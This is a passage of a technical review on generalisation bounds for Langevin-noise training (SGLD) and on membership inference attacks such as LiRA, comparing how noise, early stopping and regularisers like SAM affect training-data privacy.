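A predictor can overfit partway through training even if its distributions at the start and end are independent of the data. Harel and colleagues construct such a process, in which the predictor overfits after one step no matter how large N is. Langevin dynamics avoids this because the divergence between the prior and the Gibbs posterior is limited in both directions. In Heller and Fetaya's counterexample, privacy also fails in the middle of training, but the initial loss is so large that the bound on the gap would be vacuous.

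### Random labels and low temperatures

Large networks can often fit a training set even when every label is replaced with a coin flip. Their true error is then 0.5, since there is nothing to learn. An informative bound on true error must be small for the real labels but at least 0.5 for the random ones. The formula with βL₀ does not distinguish these cases, because a network that starts by giving both labels equal probability has the same L₀ in each.

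Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, distinguish them by how quickly the training loss falls as the noise decreases. Let M(γ) be the mean training loss of the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature γ. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to the inverse temperature is exactly this mean loss, so −ln Z is the area under the curve M from 0 to β. It follows that

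KL(Gibbs‖prior) = ∫₀^β (M(γ) − M(β)) dγ

On a graph of training loss against inverse temperature, the divergence is the area between the curve and its final height. The earlier limit βL₀ is the area of the rectangle that encloses the curve.

Suppose N = 8,000 and the mean loss is 0.5 up to γ = 100 and 50/γ after that. At β = 64,000, the rectangle has an area of 32,000, while the area A under the curve is about 373. For a network with zero training loss and a loss function that ranges from 0 to 1, the true error is at most

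2(A + ln(2√N/δ)) / N

This is about 0.10 at δ = 0.01. If the mean loss on random labels stayed at 0.5 until γ = 8,000, the area would be at least 4,000 and the limit would be at least 1. Both networks could have almost no training error at β = 64,000, but the one trained on random labels would have needed much weaker noise than the other to reach that error.

Maurer and colleagues also improved the bound that holds throughout training. Their limit on the divergence starts at βL₀ and moves towards the area under the curve as the distribution of the weights approaches the Gibbs posterior.

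#### Results on images

In their main experiments, Maurer and colleagues used SGLD to train networks on 8,000 images from either MNIST, split into digits 0–4 and 5–9, or CIFAR-10, split into animals and vehicles. They varied the inverse temperature β from 0 to 64,000 (β/N = 8, where N is the number of training images). With random labels, the training error of their networks with two hidden layers fell to about 0.1 or less at β = 64,000. With real MNIST labels, it had already fallen from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500.

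The table gives results for real labels. LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, a design suited to images, and the others are fully connected.

| Data and network | Limit at β = 1,000 | Limit at β = 64,000 | SGLD test error at β = 64,000 | SGD test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
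| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

For each dataset, ranking the three networks by their limits at β = 1,000 gives the same order as ranking them by their SGLD test errors at β = 64,000. This supports the idea that a network's loss under strong noise helps predict how well it will generalise under weak noise. A fully connected network and VGG-16 behaved similarly in experiments on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

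#### The calibration step

These limits are unproven because SGLD only approximates the Gibbs posterior. Maurer and colleagues estimate that a rigorous calculation would require step sizes of about 0.0000001 even under favourable assumptions, but they used 0.005 and 0.01.

To compensate, they multiply the calculated area by a calibration factor. They train the same network on random labels, for which the true error is known to be 0.5, and choose the smallest factor that keeps the random-label limit at 0.5 or above at every temperature. They apply the same factor to the area for the real labels. The limit for random labels is correct by construction, so only the results for real labels can test the method.

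The calibration factor was below 1 in all the reported experiments, so it lowered the limit each time. It was 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10 for the networks with two hidden layers, and 0.08 for LeNet-5 on MNIST. If LeNet-5 made no training errors, its limit without calibration would have been about 0.37 instead of 0.038.

LeNet-5 fitted the random labels relatively poorly. When the training error on random labels is high, a small divergence is enough to raise the limit to 0.5. A small calibration factor may therefore mean that the network cannot fit random labels, rather than that the calculated area was too large.

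Maurer and colleagues assume that the ratio between the areas for real and random labels equals the ratio between the true divergences. They sketch a justification for Bayesian linear regression at low temperatures, but not for deep networks in general. The factor varied by only about 0.02 across ten random seeds, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that the assumption is right.

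They also tested the original ten-class MNIST task with the full dataset. The calibrated limit was 0.247 for a fully connected network and 0.203 for a convolutional one, against test errors of 0.034 and 0.018. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) had reported best limits of 0.316 and 0.217 for the same architectures, using priors that did not depend on the data. The 2021 method requires a special training objective but not this calibration.

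### A bound on the error itself

A small gap does not guarantee accurate predictions. Ge and colleagues instead bound the excess risk, the expected loss on new data minus that of the best possible predictor. Their work belongs to a line of trajectory-based analyses that runs from Mou and colleagues to Dadi and Cevher (2025). Up to constant factors, the bound is the sum of

- the excess risk of the best network of the chosen size
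- the optimisation gap, which is the amount by which the average training loss exceeds its minimum
- (KL + ln(1/δ))/N, which accounts for the weights' dependence on the data

The last term falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N, which requires the Bernstein condition. Roughly, this condition means that a predictor whose average loss is close to the best possible also has nearly the same loss as the best predictor on most records.

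More noise reduces the factor β in the limit on the divergence. But more noise also changes the gradients and can increase the optimisation gap, so the bound does not imply that more noise always helps. Ge and colleagues assume that the optimisation gap is at most of order p/N, where p is the number of weights, but do not analyse it.

If the other terms are also small enough, the excess risk falls at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. For a target function of d inputs with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the rate is N^(−2s/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and d = 4, this is 1/√N.

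These assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum in every direction, the noise raises the average training loss by about p/(2β), so an optimisation gap of order p/N requires β to be at least of order N. The theorem also requires β times a sum of squared gradients to grow no faster than a power of ln N. In the example, p is about √N, and lowering the loss by any fixed amount makes that product at least of order √N. The theorem shows how noise enters the excess risk but does not establish that ordinary SGLD achieves the best rate.

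### From privacy to generalisation

An attacker who guesses that every correctly classified record is a member of the training set has an advantage equal to the average gap between training and test error. A privacy guarantee limits any attacker's advantage, so it also limits this gap. For the German Credit run, with gradients clipped to length 1 and every step using all the records, the separation μ was 0.35, so the average gap could be at most 2Φ(0.175) − 1, or about 0.14. If the clipping length were 10, the limit would be 0.92.

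This limit applies to the average gap over training sets, so the gap for an individual dataset could be much larger. *From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) derives guarantees that hold with high probability. It uses max-information, which measures how strongly an algorithm's output depends on its whole dataset. If the max-information is k with failure probability b, an event that has probability q when a trained model is paired with a fresh dataset has probability at most e^k·q + b when the model is paired with its own training set.

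For the fresh pair, the error on the dataset falls more than t below the true error with probability at most e^(−2Nt²), so a limit on k also limits the gap. Dwork and colleagues (2015) showed that k is at most about Nε²/2 plus a smaller term for an algorithm with privacy budget ε and δ = 0. Lampert and colleagues later reduced the leading term to Nε²/8 and extended the result to positive δ.

The German Credit run with clipping at length 1 had a privacy budget of about 1.3 at δ = 0.00001. With b = 0.05, the formula gives k as about 120, so the gap is at most √((120 + ln 20)/800), or about 0.39, with probability at least 90%. This limit is weak, but it applies to clipped SGLD with step sizes used in practice and doesn't require weight decay to match the initialisation.

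The failure probability b is at least Nδ. With N = 400 records and δ = 0.00001, this minimum is 0.004, but with 100,000 records it is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bounding the generalisation gap may therefore require a much smaller δ than privacy alone does.

Privacy can also improve PAC-Bayes bounds. The prior normally has to be independent of the data, but a privately trained prior can use the data if the bound includes a penalty based on the prior's max-information, and so can lie much closer to the final weights. Lampert and colleagues trained such priors with DP-SGD and obtained informative bounds for networks with up to 13 million parameters. Their result supports the link between privacy and generalisation, but they did not compare SGLD with SGD.

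### What the bounds imply about SGD

The bound of Harel and colleagues becomes infinite as β approaches infinity. This is a limitation of the proof and does not show that SGD has a large gap. In their MNIST experiment without injected noise, the bound was vacuous, but the measured gap was only 0.023.

Other bounds cover plain SGD. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) analysed its stability in *Train Faster, Generalize Better*. In the simplest case, SGD trains on two datasets that differ in one record, with the same starting weights and the same choice of batches. If the loss is smooth and convex and the steps are small, only the record that differs can move the two sets of weights apart, by at most 2ηG/N per step on average, where G limits the gradient length. The loss on any record can change by at most G times the final distance, so

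average gap in loss ≤ 2G²·Ση / N

For logistic regression with G = 1 and the N and step sizes of the German Credit run, the limit is 0.12. Adding the same noise to both runs does not change the distance between them, so SGLD has the same limit as SGD. The stability bound therefore gives no reason to prefer SGLD in this convex case.

Bounds for SGD on deep networks are weaker. Harel and colleagues note that stability arguments only work if training takes few enough steps, and that bounds based on weight size depend exponentially on network depth. Maurer and colleagues describe a recent PAC-Bayes bound for gradient descent that does not require injected noise but grows with training time.

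Proving that SGLD has a smaller gap than SGD requires an upper limit on SGLD's gap that lies below a lower limit on SGD's. This is possible with random labels. With N = 400 and β = 40, the idealised Langevin algorithm has an average gap of at most 0.20 on at least 95% of training sets. Its true error is 0.5, so its average training error must be at least 0.30. An SGD network that fits all the random labels has a training error of 0 and a gap of 0.5. The noise provably narrows the gap here, but both models still do no better than guessing on new records.

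Harel and colleagues caution that more noise may not improve test error. They argue that a smaller gap can still be useful because the user can tell from a high training error that the model has not learned anything that generalises. Without noise, training error could be low despite that failure.

In linear regression with d inputs and more records than inputs, noise can make the bound on the gap small while adding little to the loss. It adds about d/(2β) to the expected loss on new data, and both this increase and the bound are small if β is much larger than d and much smaller than N. With d = 100, β = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and an initial loss of 1.5, the noise adds 0.005 to the loss and the bound is about 0.09. By this formula, no value of β meets both conditions for a network with more weights than records, although noise may add less to the network's loss if that loss is flat in most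 directions.

In the image experiments of Maurer and colleagues, SGD had a lower test error than SGLD at β/N = 8 in five of the six comparisons. They do not report training errors for those SGD networks, so the results cannot show which method had the smaller gap.

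## Why a small gap can still leak membership

The gap between training and test accuracy sets a minimum for membership leakage but no maximum. The minimum holds because an attacker who calls every correctly classified record a member has an average advantage equal to the gap, as Yeom and colleagues proved.

With SGLD's gap of 0.075 on German Credit, this attacker would label 811 of 1,000 members and 736 of 1,000 non-members as members. The attack identifies members poorly, because 736 of the 1,547 people it labels as members were never in the training set.

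The theorem also covers any loss that cannot exceed a limit B. The attacker calls a record a non-member with probability loss/B, and the advantage is the gap in average loss divided by B. A large gap therefore always means leakage, but membership can still leak when the gap is small, because another attacker may do much better than these two.

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for every member and 0.70 for every non-member. It classifies every record correctly, so the gap in accuracy is zero. But the losses are 0.01 for members and 0.36 for non-members, so a threshold attack with a cut-off of 0.1 correctly separates all members from non-members.

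Yeom and colleagues also showed that a malicious developer can plant a leak with almost no effect on the gap. The altered training algorithm uses secret keys to derive k artificial inputs from each training record, and trains the model to give them pseudorandom labels. An attacker with the keys checks whether the model gives those labels. With two possible labels, a non-member passes ten checks by chance about once in 1,000 times, so the attacker's advantage is about 0.999. This proves that a small gap alone does not limit leakage, but it is not evidence about training without sabotage.

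### Unusual records in models that generalise well

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, found membership leaks in honestly trained networks whose training and test accuracies differed by less than 0.01. Their attacker targets only unusual records, those that probably have no close neighbour in the training set. To find them, the attacker trains reference models on similar data without the target record, and describes each record by the output of the models' last layer before it is converted to probabilities. The attacker calls a selected record a member if the target model's loss on it is unusually low compared with the reference models' losses.

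On the MNIST digits, this procedure selected 16 of 20,000 images. Long and colleagues trained 100 target models and put each selected image in half of the training sets, which gave 800 cases where the image was a member and 800 where it was not. With a cut-off at the lowest 1% of reference losses, the attacker correctly identified 591 members and wrongly labelled 42 non-members as members. That cut-off should have produced about eight false positives, so the attacker's stated confidence was too high. The leak is still clear, and a much stricter cut-off identified 195 members with no false positives.

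The results were weaker on other data. For 13 unusual people in the Adult census data, the attacker made 34 correct identifications out of 650 and 12 false ones. For five patients in a breast cancer dataset, it made 8 correct identifications out of 250 and 1 false one.

Longer training increased leakage, even though the gap between training and test accuracy stayed at 0.01. After 1,000 epochs on MNIST, the accuracies were 0.97 and 0.96, and the attacker identified 6% of the members among the selected images. After 10,000 epochs, the accuracies were 0.99 and 0.98, and the attacker identified 74%. The selected images differed between the two cases, so the comparison is not exact. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, cut the number of selected images from 52 to one. The attacker could still sometimes identify that image, though the paper gives two different rates for the stronger penalty,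 4% and 34%.

A record can also influence a model's output on other inputs. For one person in the Adult dataset, the loss on that person's own record revealed nothing at the 1% cut-off. By querying other inputs that the record affected, the attacker detected the record in 14% of the models trained on it, with no false positives. An attack that uses only each record's own loss can miss such leaks.

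### Why average scores miss the exposed few

Suppose an attacker scores 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members of two models, and the AUC is 0.53 for both.

- In model A, the scores of members and non-members follow the same bell curve, except that the members' curve sits 0.106 standard deviations higher.
- In model B, 100 members score higher than every non-member. The other 9,900 have an AUC of 0.525, so the total is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.525 ≈ 0.53.

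An attacker who accepts one false accusation can expect to identify one or two members of model A's training set, which is little better than guessing. For model B, the attacker identifies at least 100 members, and about 99% of the accusations are correct. One per cent of model B's members have lost their privacy almost completely, but this adds only about 0.005 to the AUC.

On German Credit, 1% of the training set is four people, and exposing them would change the AUC by less than its sampling error. Wu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.536 for SGLD, which is compatible with either pattern.

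Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should instead report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, typically 0.1%. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. This metric suits an attacker who wants to be sure about a few people, or one who uses membership inference as a step towards extracting training data, where false positives waste effort.

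Carlini and colleagues tested the threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 92%. The attack was right about 60% of the time, but it could confidently identify only non-members. Among the 1% of records with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be surest of membership, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, all were non-members.

### Comparing each record with itself

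The threshold attack fails because some records are easy. A clear photograph of a horse has a low loss whether or not the network trained on it, while an odd photograph may have a moderate loss only because the network did. Carlini and colleagues therefore designed the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which judges each record by its own standard:

1. Train many shadow models, imitations of the target, with the record in half of their training sets.
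2. For each one, take the probability p that it gives to the correct label and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record and another to those from models trained without it.
4. Calculate the same value for the target model, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

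Suppose the values for an odd photograph average 3 with it in the training set and −1 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, which converts to 2.2. This value is about 120 times as likely if the photograph was a member. For the horse, the averages are 7.0 and 6.8, and the target's probability is 0.999, which converts to 6.9. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so LiRA gives no evidence about the horse's membership. The threshold attack would instead rank the horse as more likely to be a member, because its loss is 0.001, compared with 0.105 for the odd photograph.

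The table compares attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The true-positive rates are measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | True-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Attack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate, CIFAR-100 | Attack accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold attack | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
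| Later version of the attack by Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 53.5% | 4.7% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy because it makes confident guesses only about outliers, but it identifies more members than the two attacks above it. Ranking attacks by average accuracy can therefore put them in the wrong order.

The generalisation gap is also an unreliable guide to these rates. Across many CIFAR-10 networks, those with larger gaps tended to be more vulnerable, but Carlini and colleagues found networks with identical gaps whose vulnerability differed by a factor of 100. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of test loss to training loss is strongly related to LiRA's success. This ratio is easy to compute and can serve as a warning sign, but it is an average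 and could not reveal four exposed people among 400.

### The case that these attacks are weak

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven optimisers and several strengths of weight penalty and dropout. They then trained a small attack network to recognise members from the target model's class probabilities. The attacker had every training and test record, along with its true membership status. The attack's average accuracy stayed close to 50%, and the highest for any dropout setting was about 54.5%.

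They got similar results with deeper networks and with tabular and text data. On VGG-11, an attacker who knew the membership of many leaked records averaged 55.4% accuracy, and reached 58% at best. They concluded that the gap matters more than the choice of regulariser.

These figures are compatible with those of Carlini and colleagues. VGG-11 had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 92.4%, so a simple attack that labels every correctly classified record a member would be right 53.8% of the time. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos applied a single classifier to all records, without giving it the correct labels or calibrating it for each record. They measured only average accuracy, attributed small deviations from 50% to a few vulnerable records, and left the study of those records to future work. Their results show that an attacker cannot reliably sort a whole dataset into members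 and non-members, but model B in the example above would pass the same test.

They also make practical objections to the stronger attacks. LiRA requires many shadow models and some knowledge of the target, and Carlini and colleagues let the shadow models' training data overlap with the target's. But the attack worked just as well when Carlini and colleagues used entirely separate data from the same source. Guessing the target's architecture wrong made little difference if the shadow models' architecture was similar. Data from a different source did weaken the attack.

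Long and colleagues found few vulnerable records, and a developer could remove outliers before training. But Feldman and Zhang found that networks need many of the rare examples they memorise, so removing outliers can make them less accurate.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, reviewed representative attacks and judged them weak threats under realistic conditions. They warn that using such attacks to measure privacy can exaggerate the risk and lead developers to sacrifice accuracy for needlessly strong defences. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) gives a reason to use them anyway: membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so it can reveal problems that make worse attacks possible, such as the reconstruction of training data. This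 diagnostic use is the relevant one for comparing SGLD with SGD, where the aim is to find out which model reveals more to a capable tester, even if few real attackers have the tester's resources.

### The most vulnerable record

Measuring attacks at a low false-positive rate only partly solves the problem of averages, because the true-positive rate is itself an average over members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately flawed defence that publishes only whether one particular person is in the dataset. With 50,000 records, no attacker's true-positive rate can exceed their false-positive rate by more than 0.002 percentage points. The defence therefore looks nearly perfect, and even better as records are added, although it gives that one person no privacy.

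Ordinary training produces a milder version of the same pattern. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure LiRA's success on each photograph separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of members across the dataset, but its true-positive rate on the most vulnerable photograph was 99.9%. Under strict differential privacy with a privacy budget of ε, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, so a rate of 99.9% would rule out any ε below about 6.9. The most vulnerable photographs were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as a boat on land.

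Training 20,000 networks is impractical for most researchers, so Aerni and colleagues developed a test that needs far fewer. They choose 500 "canaries", records meant to be as vulnerable as the worst real ones, and train 64 networks, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. Using the 500 most vulnerable photographs as canaries gave a true-positive rate of only 63%, because vulnerability falls off quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled photographs came close to the worst-case rate of 99.9%. No general rule predicts random labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

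Aerni and colleagues applied this test to five defences without formal guarantees, all with accuracies of at least 88% on CIFAR-10. Earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten because they averaged over the dataset, and many also used weak attacks or did not adapt the attack to the defence. One of the five defences, RelaxLoss, reverses the training step whenever the loss on a batch falls below a chosen level, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. SGLD also fitted its training data less closely than SGD on German Credit, where its training accuracy was lower. RelaxLoss did not effectively protect the canaries, which is a reason not to infer strong privacy for SGLD from its looser fit.

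DP-SGD tuned for accuracy protected the canaries better than any of the five, even though its noise was too weak for a meaningful formal guarantee. Carlini and colleagues had similarly found, across whole datasets, that very little noise reduced LiRA to chance when combined with gradient clipping at a fairly high limit. Noise can therefore help in practice even when the proofs guarantee nothing useful. But these networks were also trained with clipping, which plain SGLD lacks, and clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably.

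### The missing test of SGLD

The published comparisons of SGLD with SGD rely on AUC and average attack accuracy. Wu and colleagues could have used the same losses on IDC to calculate the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which allows about 43 false accusations. German Credit, with only 300 test records, is too small to measure that rate, because one false accusation is already 0.33%. On either dataset, a threshold attack would probably have missed the most exposed records.

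Heller and Fetaya's audit of SGLD on MNIST did target an exposed record, but it used a single altered image, and its 500 test networks were too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The evidence still lacks a per-record attack on many such records, run on both SGLD-trained and SGD-trained models.

Aerni and colleagues' protocol would suit CIFAR-10. A researcher would choose 500 photographs, give them random wrong labels and include each in a random half of 64 training runs, with the other 49,500 photographs always present. They would do this for each training method and attack each network using the other 63 from the same method as shadow models. This would give 32,000 guesses per method, half of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 16 non-members wrongly identified as members.

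Five methods would be enough for a first answer: SGD, SGD stopped early, and SGLD at three values of β/N. All five should use the same step sizes and weight decay, and the early-stopped SGD should match the training accuracy of one of the SGLD settings. The comparison would need 320 networks in total, which would take 32 hours to train at the six minutes per network that Carlini and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

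The shadow models for SGLD must use SGLD at the same noise level, because noise changes the spread of the values that LiRA compares. If the values for a canary average 4 units higher when it is in the training set and have a standard deviation of 1, the attacker identifies it 82% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If noise doubled the standard deviation without moving the averages, the attacker would identify it 14% of the time at the same false-positive rate. SGLD could also bring the averages closer together by fitting the canary less well, but early stopping could do the same. Reporting the averages and the spread separately would help distinguish a wider spread from a weaker fit.

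Pooling the canaries can also mislead. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show that a pooled false-positive rate can hide different rates for different records. A pooled rate of 0.1% over 500 canaries could mean that the attacker wrongly labels one canary as a member in half of the runs without it and never mislabels the others. They propose corrections, the simplest of which requires no extra computation. *LeakBoost* (2026), which introduces a new attack, also reports the area under the curve restricted to low false-positive rates, which it describes as more stable than the rate at a single point.

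The medical and credit data would require changes to the design. IDC contains many patches from the same tissue sample, and *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) notes earlier findings that models often respond to non-members that resemble training records as if they were members. Each canary should therefore come from a different patient, with no other patches from those patients in the training set.

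German Credit has too few records for 500 canaries, but its network is small enough to train 1,600 times, and 20 canaries in each run would give the same 32,000 guesses. Mislabelled records may make poor canaries there, because the networks misclassify about a quarter of new applicants and a wrong label would not stand out much. Applicants with rare combinations of features may be more exposed, and a pilot study with SGD could identify them.

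## Whether other regularisers do as well as noise

Besides the added noise, the SGLD networks in Wu and colleagues' experiments fitted the training data less closely than the SGD networks, had a prior that acts as weight decay, and may have learned at a different speed. Each of these differences can reduce leakage without Langevin noise. A user of plain SGD can get them more easily by stopping early, penalising large weights or changing the step size.

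Noise can also change the speed of learning indirectly, by changing the size of the weights. ResNet-18 normally follows its main layers with batch normalisation, so multiplying all the weights of such a layer by ten leaves the output unchanged, and only the direction of the weight vector matters. A longer vector gets a proportionally smaller gradient, and a step of a given length also turns it less, so the turn per step is inversely proportional to the square of the vector's length. *A Walk with SGD* (2018) reports that noise of equal strength in all directions led to solutions with much larger weights.

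The effect could be large on IDC. Wu and colleagues start with weights that have a variance of 0.01. By their printed formula with the halving schedule, noise and weight decay together would raise the variance to about 0.70 by the end of the run. The weight vectors would then be about 8 times as long as at the start, and each gradient step would turn them about 1/70 as much. SGD with a much smaller step size late in training might behave similarly.

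The simplest control is to run the SGLD code with the noise term deleted and the prior, batches and step sizes unchanged. The noise-free network will probably still fit the training data better than the SGLD network, so the researcher can save it after every epoch and pick the version with the same training accuracy. If the test accuracies match too, both networks have the same generalisation gap.

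Suppose SGLD ends with a training accuracy of 0.81, a test accuracy of 0.74 and an attack AUC of 0.54. If the noise-free run also has an AUC of 0.54 when it reaches the same two accuracies, stopping it there works as well as adding noise. If its AUC at that point is 0.60, the noise reduces leakage by more than a weaker fit alone would. Matching the runs on test accuracy alone shows how much two equally useful models leak, which is a more practical question.

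### Noise against early stopping

Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, compared leakage and test accuracy after every epoch. They tested DP-SGD rather than SGLD, but varied the noise while keeping the clipping fixed.

Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. From each dataset, they took 25,000 images as members and 5,000 as non-members, and used the rest to train one of the attacks. They trained a ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet, for 15 epochs with a batch size of 32, and repeated every experiment ten times.

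They ran a threshold attack with the average training loss as its cut-off, and a neural-network attack that learns from one shadow model. The two gave similar results. They measured privacy by the attack's error rate, averaged over members and non-members, so 0.5 means that the attacker is guessing.

The CIFAR-100 experiments clipped gradients at length 1 and used noise multipliers from 0 to 0.05. More noise lowered both leakage and test accuracy. But for nearly every noisy model, there was an epoch at which the noise-free run leaked no more and was at least as accurate. The best setting of DP-SGD was therefore the one with no noise, which gives no differential privacy. The formal guarantees of the noisy runs were also meaningless, because their privacy budgets were about 7,000 at a multiplier of 0.05 and 186,000 at 0.01.

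These noise levels were very low for SGLD. With the usual definition of the multiplier and the initial step size of 0.01, β/N is between about 3,300 and 82,000, whereas Wu and colleagues' formula implies β/N = 1. The noise could still disrupt training because ResNet50 has about 24 million weights. At a multiplier of 0.05, the noise vector added to the average gradient is more than seven times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. The result is good evidence that early stopping beats weak noise in a large network, but it does not test stronger noise in a small network like the one used for German Credit.

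Liu and colleagues also compared three regularisers on CIFAR-100:

- L2 regularisation with a coefficient of 0.025, which is 50 times their default
- dropout of 60% before the last layer
- sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss

At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training away from narrow valleys in the loss surface.

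After the last epoch, SAM leaked the most, followed by plain SGD and L2 regularisation, and dropout leaked the least. Comparing all epochs changed the order, because SAM reached a given test accuracy with less leakage than the others. With the same clipping, SAM also had a better trade-off between accuracy and leakage than noise-free DP-SGD, and adding noise to SAM made that trade-off worse.

The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, even though DP-SGD had a meaningful privacy budget of 3 there. DP-SGD reduced the attack to random guessing with a test accuracy of about 86%, but SAM had a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The noise was stronger than on CIFAR-100 but still corresponded to a β/N of about 190.

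#### The outlier result

Liu and colleagues also looked for vulnerable records, meaning those the threshold attack classified correctly in all ten runs. Averaged over members and non-members, the share of vulnerable records was about the same for every method at a given test accuracy. But DP-SGD had more of them among members than the SGD baseline or SAM, and fewer among non-members. Liu and colleagues considered this a serious problem, since revealing that someone is in a dataset usually does more harm than revealing that they are not.

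However, their definition of an outlier also includes records that are not exposed. The plotted shares of outliers run from about 40% to 90%, far too high for unusual cases. The threshold attack labels an easily recognised image a member every time, so any such image in the training set counts as an outlier, even though its loss gives no evidence of membership.

If an attack labelled every record a member, all members and no non-members would count as outliers. DP-SGD shifted the results in this direction without changing the average, which is the pattern we would expect if the attack had labelled more records as members. To show that a member is exposed, a researcher must also test models trained without that record.

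### Regularisers under stronger attacks

Average-case attacks can make regularisers look safer than they are, because they miss the few most exposed records. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences, one of which trains the final network only on synthetic images. That defence looked the most private when attack success was averaged over the dataset, but LiRA identified 72% of its mislabelled canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

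In tests by Aerni and colleagues, DP-SGD protected the canaries best. They tuned one version to at least 88% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and another to at least 91%. Even the most private of the five other defences leaked ten times as much as the 88% version. The other defences with accuracy similar to the 91% version had true-positive rates at least 5.5 times as high. The formal privacy budget was above 3,000 for the 88% version and above 100 million for the 91% version. When they tuned DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it no longer protected the canaries well either.

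This undermines the general conclusion of Liu and colleagues that ordinary regularisers protect better than DP-SGD, but it does not reverse their ranking of SAM, because the five defences did not include SAM, dropout or ordinary weight decay. Aerni and colleagues' DP-SGD also differed from ordinary training in several ways, including clipping, noise, the use of several altered copies of each image per step and averaging of the weights over time, so we cannot tell from their comparison how much of the protection came from the noise.

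Kim, Agrawal and colleagues did test SAM with strong attacks in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023), and found that it leaks more than SGD. For each dataset, they trained 256 networks on random halves of the data, attacked one and used the others as shadow models. The table gives the true-positive rates of their LiRA attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Purchase-100 contains shopping records and Texas-100 contains hospital records.

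| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM | AUC, SGD | AUC, SAM | True-positive rate, SGD | True-positive rate, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 0.926 | 0.937 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 0.730 | 0.764 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Purchase-100 | 76.5% | 77.4% | 0.689 | 0.702 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas-100 | 46.9% | 49.2% | 0.808 | 0.816 | 6.9% | 8.2% |

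Networks trained with SAM were more accurate than those trained with SGD on all four datasets, but they also leaked more. In a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10, threshold attacks were 61.6% accurate against networks trained with SAM and 59.4% accurate against those trained with SGD.

The results of Liu and of Kim conflict less than they appear to. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, SAM also leaked the most when training ran to the end, and it leaked less only when they compared epochs at equal test accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not match accuracies, and in their threshold experiments they chose the models with the best validation accuracy. A SAM network stopped at SGD's accuracy might leak less than SGD under LiRA too, but neither study tested this.

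Kim and colleagues explain the extra leakage by arguing that the features that made the SAM-trained network more accurate also made some training records easier to detect. They estimated memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 with Feldman and Zhang's method and found that SAM memorised many moderately unusual images, such as tigers in water, more strongly. Its gains in test accuracy came mainly from similarly unusual test images.

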